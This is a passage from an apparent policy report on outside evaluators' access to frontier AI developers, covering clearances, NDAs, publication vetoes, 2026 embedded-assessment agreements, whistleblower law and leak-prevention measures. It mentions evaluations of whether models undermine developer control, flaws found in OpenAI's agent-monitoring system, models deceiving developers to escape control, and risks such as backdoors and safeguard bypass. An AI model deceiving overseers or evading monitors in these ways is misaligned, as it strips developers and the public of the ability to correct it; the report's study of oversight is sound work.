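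The requirements also narrow the pool of advisers, which affects the advice. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, and others have family abroad or don't want investigators asking about their private lives. Those who remain will more often come from defence contractors and national laboratories. They may know a lot about attacks on computer networks, but less about how a language model behaves when a prompt looks like a test. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. This would save time but do less to widen the range of backgrounds.

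Clearances can also restrict what an expert publishes for the rest of her career. People given access to compartmented intelligence generally have to submit later writing on related subjects for government review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim it contained classified information. A researcher who regularly writes about AI security might reasonably refuse a clearance on these terms. If she accepts one to advise the government, the public may lose an independent critic.

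An agency can limit the cost by clearing only the people who must read the classified parts. Much of a test's design is ordinary statistics and software engineering, so uncleared experts could use an unclassified practice version with different targets to review how many attempts the testers made, how they scored them and what tools they gave the model.

### A cleared expert who disagrees

Suppose officials find that a new model is below the threshold for a covered frontier model. A cleared adviser who has read the assessment thinks they are wrong because the testers stopped each attempt too early, but the length of the attempts is classified. The developer releases the model, and journalists ask the adviser whether the government's review was sound.

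The adviser cannot publicly give her reason for disagreeing, and if the finding is classified, she may not be able to say that she disagrees. She can record her dissent inside the agency. She can also challenge the classification under Executive Order 13526, which bars officials from classifying information to conceal an error or avoid embarrassment, and she can appeal to an interagency panel. She might get the length of the attempts declassified, since it reveals little about how to attack anything, but the appeal could easily end too late to affect the decision it concerns.

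American law protects some reports to inspectors general and to the congressional intelligence committees. The main procedure for intelligence staff and contractors covers serious problems and breaches of law, but not differences of opinion about public policy. It is uncertain whether a technical dispute over a test would qualify. In Britain, an adviser could raise the matter internally or ask for permission to speak, but would have no public-interest defence for speaking without it.

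If officials did let her announce that she disagreed, but not why, the public would learn something. For example, if official findings of this kind were wrong 10 per cent of the time, and an adviser dissented from 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones, her dissent would raise the probability of an error from 10 to 25 per cent. Three independent dissents would raise it to 75 per cent. In practice the advisers would have read the same file and talked to one another, so three dissents would count for less. Listeners also could not tell whether she had found a flaw or generally disliked the agency.

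The best-known example of such a dispute concerns aluminium tubes bought by Iraq. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies believed the tubes were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department, which had the government's leading experts on the technology, thought they were probably for something else. The public version of the assessment mentioned that some specialists disagreed, but did not identify them or describe their expertise. Investigators concluded after the invasion that the tubes had been for rockets. Readers in 2002 had little reason to prefer the minority view, but might have done so if they had known whose it was.

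A government that wants outsiders to trust a classified AI assessment could therefore publish how many advisers reviewed it, their fields, how many disagreed and how confident they were. The five senators asked for a suitable format, an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. An adviser can best insist on such a summary before she starts work, when she can still turn the task down.

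## Non-disclosure agreements and the right to publish

An expert who examines a model at a developer's invitation usually needs no security clearance, because the evidence belongs to the company. Her duty to keep it secret comes mainly from a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what she may reveal. Two experts who read the same records may be free to publish very different things, depending on what they signed.

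### The clauses of an agreement

OpenAI's published contract excerpts call the outside party "Supplier" in some places and "Researcher" in others, so they probably come from more than one contract. A hypothetical researcher agrees to all the excerpted terms, tests an unreleased model for three weeks and wants to write a paper about it.

Nearly everything an outside adviser learns about OpenAI is confidential, and so is her own work product. OpenAI also treats the outputs of any "Non-Public Model" as confidential, including replies to her own prompts. If OpenAI has released the model by the date she proposes to publish, its outputs no longer fall under that part of the definition of confidential information. But the definition treats each version separately, and a version without safeguards will probably never be released. Her results from that version, which may reveal the most about the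 model's dangers, could stay confidential for much longer.

An adviser's duty of confidentiality does not cover information that was already public, that she already knew, or that she got from someone entitled to share it. One excerpt requires her to be able to document such a claim. An expert who has studied deception in AI models for years would therefore be wise to write down her ideas before her first day, because otherwise she may struggle to show which were hers.

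The adviser may use confidential information only to perform her services for OpenAI, apart from a limited right to reuse her own work for non-commercial research and teaching. This clause can restrict her even when she discloses nothing. For example, if a ministry later asks her which tests to require, and she recommends one because it exposed a fault in OpenAI's model, she has arguably used confidential information even if she doesn't mention the fault.

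In one excerpt, the expert's duty of confidentiality ends two years after the disclosure, except for trade secrets, which she must protect for as long as they remain secret. If she learned something in March 2026 that was not a trade secret, she could discuss it from March 2028, when the model would probably be obsolete. But she and the company might disagree about what is a trade secret, and only a court could settle the question, so a cautious expert would not discuss anything that might be one.

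For her paper, the most important clause is the one that requires OpenAI's written approval before she publishes. OpenAI explains that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit it to those grounds. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard NDA, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. There are other ways to arrange publication. In a questionnaire for developers, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed several, including:

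- Evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model is out.
- Evaluators publish after the company has reviewed the text and possibly redacted it.
- The company promises in advance to reproduce the evaluators' report in its model card without redactions.

If the company can redact an adviser's text, she needs to know on what grounds, and whether she may tell readers that something is missing. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a public comment: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato added that none had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers could not check that claim, but they knew what kind of material was missing.

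When a law or court order requires the expert to disclose something, she must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the court ordered an assessor to hand over relevant records, the assessor could comply without breaking a contract with these terms.

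### Keeping secrets and controlling conclusions

A duty of secrecy limits the evidence an expert can cite but does not stop her from publishing her conclusion. She could still write that she considers a model's safeguards inadequate, that her reasons rest partly on records she cannot describe, and that a government should ask for those records. A company with a veto over publication could block all three statements.

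If a company can veto publication of a review, readers may underestimate the risk from its model. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and she knows that the reviewer would criticise 60 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A favourable review would lower her estimate to 10 per cent, and a critical one would raise it to 60 per cent. If the company can block the review but not influence its wording, a favourable review is as informative as it would be without the veto, because the reviewer still had to reach that opinion. But if the company blocks a critical review and the reader doesn't know that anybody was reviewing the model, her estimate stays at about 20 per cent when it should be 60.

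A company can reduce this loss by letting the reviewer announce the work in advance, because a long silence afterward would then be a warning to readers. The loss is greater if the company hires several reviewers and publishes only the most favorable review, or if reviewers soften their wording because they expect a veto.

Heavy redaction can weaken an expert's report even when she is free to state her conclusions. If a company removes all the evidence for a conclusion critical of it, its defenders can dismiss that conclusion as unsupported. An agreement can guard against this by prohibiting redactions made only to hide unfavourable findings, and by letting the expert explain how the remaining redactions affect her argument.

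### The arrangements of 2026

| Arrangement | What the experts can see | The company's control over publication | What they may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Approval required | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval; Anthropic may redact | They may challenge redactions publicly |
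| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Similar to the second tier | They may challenge redactions publicly |
| OpenAI's summer pilot (METR and Redwood Research) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad public summary only; OpenAI may redact | They may not independently disclose them |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | They may explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
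| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | They may say whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) sets out a plan for evaluators to see evidence that is too dangerous or commercially sensitive for the public, and to publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They may not see customer data or legally privileged information, and accounts differ on whether they may see the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents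 and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has less access and less freedom to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider expanding its access and freedom to publish afterwards. The sensitive subject matter is a good reason to restrict what SecureBio reveals about pathogens, but a weaker reason to require approval of the whole review, since the second tier's redactions would also keep dangerous details secret. The tiers thus tie how much an expert sees to whether the company can stop her from publishing, though these are separate decisions. An expert with narrow access could safely have a right to publish, because she would have fewer secrets to reveal.

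These terms resulted from hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. NDTV cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

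In an OpenAI pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October.

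OpenAI had good reason to keep details of weaknesses in its monitoring private, at least until it had fixed them. That does not explain why the researchers could not independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted something, since this need not reveal anything about the weakness. METR and Redwood reported this restriction, so readers knew the summary might have gaps. They also said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes and expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

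In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internals). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, outlines common protocols that include a way to resolve disputes, cooling-off periods, and "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, responsible disclosure normally means giving a company time to fix a weakness before anybody publishes it. Such a delay protects the public without suppressing the finding, as long as it has an end date.

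The agreements differ considerably. In one, Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether a company's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

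Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of these contracts. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It can ask for more access during the work, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

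Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about that model. Even if the model behaved much worse than the released ones, the public report could not include that finding. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. People with authority over the company would therefore see the finding, but it would be kept from everyone else, including outside experts who might interpret it differently.

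METR's agreement covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have agreed only preliminarily on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which may be useful for safety but shouldn't count as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

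### What employees tell an assessor

Apollo has accepted an unusual rule on information from OpenAI's staff. It may publish something it learned in a conversation only if OpenAI confirms it as an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team stopped checking a certain kind of alert in August. If Apollo had the monitoring records, it could check them for a gap and publish any it found. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could not easily tell whether the engineer was wrong, the company regarded the matter as a trade secret, or it did not want to admit the lapse.

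There are good reasons for a rule like this. Employees misremember, and they often know only their own part of a large company. The company is also responsible for the accuracy of an official statement, but it can disown an employee's informal remark. However, the rule means that Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what it heard from employees before it can publish, and in a small team OpenAI could easily guess who said it.

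The restrictions on who may speak to Apollo add to this problem. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to others, which helps if they know whom to ask for, but not if an employee they don't know of has a worry she would share only in private. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic handled this better in principle, since employees could volunteer for private interviews.

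A rule could keep the benefits by requiring Apollo to confirm important facts before publishing them, while allowing confirmation from sources other than the company when records are missing. Two employees who independently gave the same account might be enough, if Apollo described its evidence as testimony so that readers could decide how far to trust it.

### Whether OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge

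On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" after Anthropic made a similar commitment. Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of this pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

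Three former OpenAI safety researchers, whom thezvi describes as closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face attack, consider the conditions unacceptable. They argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and they see the announcement as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week at the company he heard outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised the access, and nobody had a good answer.

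OpenAI had recently dismissed all three researchers. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing in an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks that either way they could discourage the remaining staff from speaking openly to assessors. The researchers have a personal dispute with OpenAI, but they also know better than most people what its employees can see.

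OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was granting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the most important safety claims. OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. thezvi finds that plausible, but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

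"Employee-like" is imprecise, since many employees cannot see most of a company's secrets either. METR has proposed a more useful standard, that evaluators' access to code and infrastructure should ideally match what an employee studying similar questions typically has. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this standard; it was published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. An OpenAI researcher studying deception could presumably ask any colleague about an odd result and search old discussions of it, but Apollo's team cannot. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

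The November terms therefore do not meet the pledge on any ordinary reading. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI could still keep its promise in a later phase. It and Transluce plan an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access, but they have not settled the details. The current agreements already let outsiders examine training records and internal tests that almost none of them had seen before. Their main gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

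### A danger outside the agreed scope

An assessor has agreed to judge a company's tests for deception. In the transcripts, she notices that a model used only inside the company has repeatedly given workable help with making a pathogen. In its published safety framework, the company says it would stop using such a model until it had better safeguards, but her contact tells her this is outside her scope.

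She should first raise the matter with more senior people at the company, because that is fast and doesn't breach confidentiality. Transluce's terms let it escalate disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. If her contract has no such clause, she can still write to the executives, because the information is already the company's own. She should keep a record of what she reported and when, as far as her contract allows.

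If the company does not act on an adviser's concerns, she may want to tell a government. The main federal protection is 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, and the statute counts individual contractors and consultants as employees. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that person in a federal trade-secret case.

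The condition about a violation of law could be hard for her to meet, because a model can be dangerous without its developer breaking any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, helps her indirectly. It lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own published framework. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company is subject to that law, she could reasonably suspect a violation and report it to the state's attorney general. Her position would be weaker if the company had made no promise about such a model in its framework.

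Section 1833(b) has other limits. It gives immunity under trade-secret law and does not expressly bar a claim for breach of contract. American courts have often refused to enforce contracts that would stop people from reporting wrongdoing to the authorities, but an adviser could not be certain of winning. The immunity also protects "an individual", so if the adviser's employer signed the NDA, the AI company might sue the employer or end the employer's access.

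SB 53 has stronger protections for whistleblowers, but mostly for people inside the company. A developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against her for doing so. The law defines that risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an outside assessor will normally not qualify, although her work may be much the same. SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

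SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. The assessor could use it, but the law would not protect her if the company then took action against her. Dangerous behaviour counts as an incident only in certain cases, such as when harm has occurred or when a model has deceived its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

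| Whom she tells | Protection | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company's executives or board committee | Her contract, if it provides for escalation | They may do nothing |
| Her own lawyer, in confidence | Section 1833(b), if she is reporting a suspected violation | Small |
| The state attorney general or a federal agency, in confidence | Section 1833(b), on the same condition | A contract claim, or loss of access |
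| California's public incident channel | Section 1833(b), if she meets its conditions | A contract claim; the event may not count as an incident |
| A journalist | None under section 1833(b) or SB 53 | A lawsuit she could well lose |

Securities law could also help if the company misled investors. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. As thezvi notes, Anthropic has filed for a public share offering, so what it tells investors about safety now matters under securities law.

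Company policies add little protection for outside experts. OpenAI recognises its employees' right to report to government agencies, but its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) leaves the conduct of suppliers to a separate code. An expert who wants the same right should have it written into her agreement. The clause could state that nothing in the contract prevents her from telling a named public authority, in confidence, about a serious danger, even if it is outside the scope of her work or breaks no law. A developer would lose little by accepting this, since the authority would also have to protect the developer's secrets.

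### Dependence on the developer's consent

Even a good contract protects an expert only while it is in force. Unless a law requires access, a developer can decline to renew the agreement or choose someone more accommodating. When Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of the pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the institute could not insist on taking part, and a small nonprofit would have even less influence. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the government and at the institute.

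Even if no developer ever makes a threat, an organisation that hopes to assess the next five models has more to lose from an angry developer than from a report that is slightly too mild. It may soften its wording or accept a redaction it could have contested. METR has linked some of its restraint in the Frontier Risk Report to its need for good relations with companies. It is in a stronger position than most because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and doesn't need developers' money, but it still needs access to their models and records.

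Payment adds another form of dependence. Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models and test safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which could give it a further reason to stay on good terms with developers. Assessors and developers can also become close in other ways. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, an assessor, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

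None of this proves that any of these organisations has slanted its findings, but readers usually cannot tell, so the terms on ending access matter. A developer that wanted to reassure readers could fix the length of an assessment in advance, give up the right to end it early except for a serious breach, and let the evaluator say publicly if the company cut it short. It could also let somebody else choose the evaluator, a choice now made by the company being examined. In Transluce's case, the company also approves individual staff. Transluce says that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but the same power would let OpenAI reject a known critic.

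### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. The largest American banks have resident examiners, government officials who work on the premises for long periods, read the bank's files and question its staff. The two roles are alike in one way, since both see how an organisation works from day to day and do not depend on a finished report.

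Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot send them away, and they can demand its records and question its officers under oath. If they find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to correct it. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it. Congress has also specifically allowed banks to show their supervisors privileged legal advice without losing the privilege against others. Anthropic has no comparable protection when it shares such advice with METR, and it excludes privileged material. If Anthropic's lawyers investigated an incident, METR might therefore miss an important part of the record.

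Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get rotating teams of examiners with decades of experience to draw on, while six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces. He and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, in the same article, both think the arrangement is better than nothing. Krell regards it as a pilot and wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities, and Strand hopes it becomes standard across the industry.

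METR has more freedom to publish than American bank examiners do. Examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating. Depositors learn of a problem only if the agency takes public action or the bank fails. METR can publish its view of Anthropic's risks and say where it thinks a redaction is unjustified. It lacks an examiner's powers and cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so publication is the main way its findings can put pressure on the company. METR would have very little influence if it also had an examiner's duty of secrecy.

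Banking also shows that access is not enough. Someone must have the power and the will to act on the dangers that examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of the weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

### What the accord and Illinois's audit law would change

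In the White House Accord, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord already has some influence. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite it in announcing their arrangements, and a company that ended all outside assessment would now be breaking a public promise to the president. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable, and its single page leaves most questions of access and publication to each company's contracts. OpenAI could plausibly claim that its November agreements satisfied the accord, even though the terms of those agreements varied widely.

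Illinois's SB 315 makes yearly audits compulsory starting in 2028. A developer subject to that law could still replace an auditor it disliked but could no longer lawfully go without one, which would weaken its bargaining position a little. An auditor who insisted on seeing a record could cite a legal duty, whereas METR and Apollo can appeal only to a contract or to the company's reputation.

A duty to have an audit does not by itself give the auditor a right to publish, or to report a danger outside the agreed scope. American securities law has useful models for both. If a listed company's auditor finds evidence of a significant illegal act, and the managers and board fail to deal with it properly, the auditor reports this formally to the board. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the commission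 itself, even if it resigns. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what that report contains. An AI audit law could create a similar duty for serious dangers, so that the expert in the example above would not have to choose between keeping to her contract and reporting the danger.

Securities rules also make it harder to dismiss an auditor quietly. A listed company that changes auditors must generally announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent significant disagreements with the old one. It must ask the former auditor to state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could still replace a critical evaluator, but the public would learn about the disagreement.

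Congress could override state requirements before the first Illinois audit takes place. According to thezvi, a leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic prepared would override significant parts of state AI law. Developers could end up with more or fewer duties to outside auditors, depending on what the federal law put in place of the state rules. Until a binding duty takes effect, an expert has the best chance of securing a right to publish before she signs, when the developer still wants her name on the assessment.

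## Leaks, theft and the means of showing information safely

A contract can set penalties for outside advisers who reveal a developer's secrets, but it cannot recover a stolen file or make advisers forget what they have read. Developers therefore also limit what advisers can see, where they can see it and what they can take away. How strict those limits should be depends on how much harm a leak would do.

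### Three harms and the information behind them

Theft of the weights is the hardest harm to reverse, because a thief can pass on copies that the developer cannot recall. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

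A rival that learns design secrets, such as a model's architecture or training methods, must still pay to train its own model, but it avoids many failed experiments. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres. The public also has an interest in preventing such leaks if they would help a less careful company catch up. Anthropic gave the risk of accelerating other developers as its reason for the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

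Other information could help criminals or terrorists do harm. Examples are a reliable way around a model's safeguards and a test transcript in which the model gives correct instructions for making a pathogen. A developer can often repair a safeguard once it learns of the leak, but nobody can withdraw the instructions.

| Information | Main harm if it leaks | Can the developer limit the damage afterwards? |
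|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can run the model without safeguards | Hardly at all |
| Architecture and training methods | Rivals catch up faster | No, but the secret loses value as designs change |
| Training data | Rivals copy the selection, or attackers learn how to corrupt later data | Partly, by changing later data |
| Details of safeguards | Users get dangerous help from the model | Often, by changing the safeguards |
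| Test transcripts | Readers learn dangerous methods directly | Only if the method depends on a flaw that someone can fix |

A developer has good reasons to let very few people see confidential information. Most evaluators are small organisations with fewer security staff than the companies they examine, and a foreign intelligence service will look for the easiest way in. One break-in at an evaluator that works with four developers could expose secrets from all four. Each additional reader also tends to add less insight than the one before, while further increasing the risk of a leak. A serious leak by one evaluator would probably lead developers to restrict the others too.

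Design secrets are particularly hard to protect because they can be short. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out at one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. But the idea that made the model better might fit in a sentence. An honest evaluator who later advises another company cannot unlearn that idea, and may use it without realising.

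There is little published evidence that outside evaluators cause such leaks. None of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe involves an evaluator leaking a closed model's weights or design. The closest cases are the LLaMA leak and an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open online containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because companies disclose few security incidents. But employees can leak secrets too, and if 500 of them already know a design, telling six equally trustworthy outsiders increases the number of possible leakers by about 1 per cent. The outsiders' own computers could add a larger risk, which is an argument for having them use the company's.

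### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on three online workshops between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations. The 39 experts who took part included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from frontier developers. The paper covers access to closed models by independent evaluators, not government regulators, so its conclusions do not transfer directly to the EU panel.

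The paper lists seven security risks:

- Model theft, either by copying the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers.
- Capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about how the developer built a model to make a similar one.
- Model manipulation, such as inserting a backdoor.
- Jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing safeguards.
- Accidental exposure, through human error or faulty systems.
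- Credential compromise, in which an attacker steals an evaluator's password or access key.
- Access persistence, in which an account keeps working after the permission has ended.

The matrix sets these risks, and "weaponisation" as a possible outcome, against eight kinds of access. A combination is rated high if the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be significantly harder. It is rated medium if the access meaningfully helps, and low if the access makes only a limited or indirect contribution.

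Suppose an evaluator wants to read a model's activations to check whether it recognises tests without saying so. Her request falls in the matrix's row for reading model internals. The matrix rates model theft as a high risk, because someone who can read the internals may be able to copy the weights, and accidental exposure as high, because a badly configured storage service could make the files public. It rates capability reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation and credential compromise as medium. Manipulation has no rating because she can read the model but not change it. Access persistence also has no rating.

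To reduce the risk of theft, the paper recommends secure hardware, a working environment that blocks data export, logged sessions and security screening of the evaluator's staff. The contract should also require the evaluator to destroy the data afterwards.

This row shows a weakness in the matrix, because it groups reading activations with reading the weights. An evaluator who receives activations for prompts she has chosen does not get a copy of the weights, so a developer that applied the high rating to her request could refuse something much safer than what the rating describes. The row also oddly lacks a rating for access persistence. The matrix rates that risk as medium for accounts that can only send prompts, and a forgotten account that can still read internals seems at least as dangerous.

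Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and accept that some of the threats are hypothetical. They based the ratings on expert judgment and published research because nobody has the data to calculate how often such leaks occur. The ratings are more useful for comparing requests than for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, while sending prompts and reading test results are the least risky overall. This is encouraging because records and follow-up questions produced most of the corrections in METR's reviews of Anthropic. But test results are rated high for accidental exposure, so people allowed to read them would also need to handle them carefully.

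### What each protection prevents and costs

If an evaluator works on the developer's laptop at the developer's office, malware on her own computer cannot reach the files, and the company can block and record attempts to copy them. She could still photograph the screen or remember what was on it. She also can't use some of her tools, and the company can follow her work closely enough to see what she suspects. Such monitoring matters more when she is investigating the company's conduct than when she is testing its model.

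An employee who escorts an outside adviser can keep her away from other teams' whiteboards and unattended computers. OpenAI used both escorts and on-site devices in its summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research. However, other employees may not speak frankly in front of a colleague. A company can reduce this problem by escorting the adviser through the building but letting her interview employees without the escort present.

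**Secure rooms.** A room without phones or an outside network connection makes it much harder to photograph documents or send out large files. Soundproofing and searches for hidden microphones help protect conversations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that somebody was arrested shortly before October for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms. Evaluators have to travel to a secure room and cannot easily consult a colleague elsewhere, so a question that would take five minutes online may take a day.

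**Remote queries.** Letting an evaluator run experiments on the developer's server, without a copy of the weights, protects against theft of the whole model better than any other form of remote access. Some risk remains because each answer reveals a little about the model. Hurel and colleagues note that researchers have extracted part of a commercial model through its ordinary interface. The developer can limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns, but an evaluator measuring a rare behaviour also needs thousands of similar queries.

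**Secure hardware.** Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, which keeps data encrypted in memory while they work on it. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running. This could protect the weights from the evaluator and her test questions from the developer. If the statement included a digital fingerprint of the weights, she could also check that the server was running the same model throughout, without relying on the company's word. But processing can be slower, somebody has to build and maintain the system, and attackers have inferred secrets from such hardware, for example from its timing or power use.

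**Small teams and time limits.** A developer that admits only six named people can screen each of them and has fewer suspects after a leak. If their accounts expire automatically, nobody has to remember to close them. But a small team may lack the specialist who would have noticed a problem, and an expired account prevents the evaluator from rechecking a result that the developer later disputes. The developer could keep the model and records and reopen access for such a recheck.

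Most of these measures work better against the theft of large files than against the spread of ideas. A locked-down laptop can keep two terabytes of weights in the building, but the company has to rely mainly on the evaluator's discretion and the contract to protect a design that someone can describe from memory. It can review the text for dangerous details before publication.

### How METR handles other companies' secrets

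METR published a description of its precautions in February 2026. They are examples of how an evaluator can protect information after it has left the developer's premises.

When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is, and refer to its developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can prompt it or read its answers. They use a secret copy of METR's analysis code, so that colleagues who work on the same software do not come across the project.

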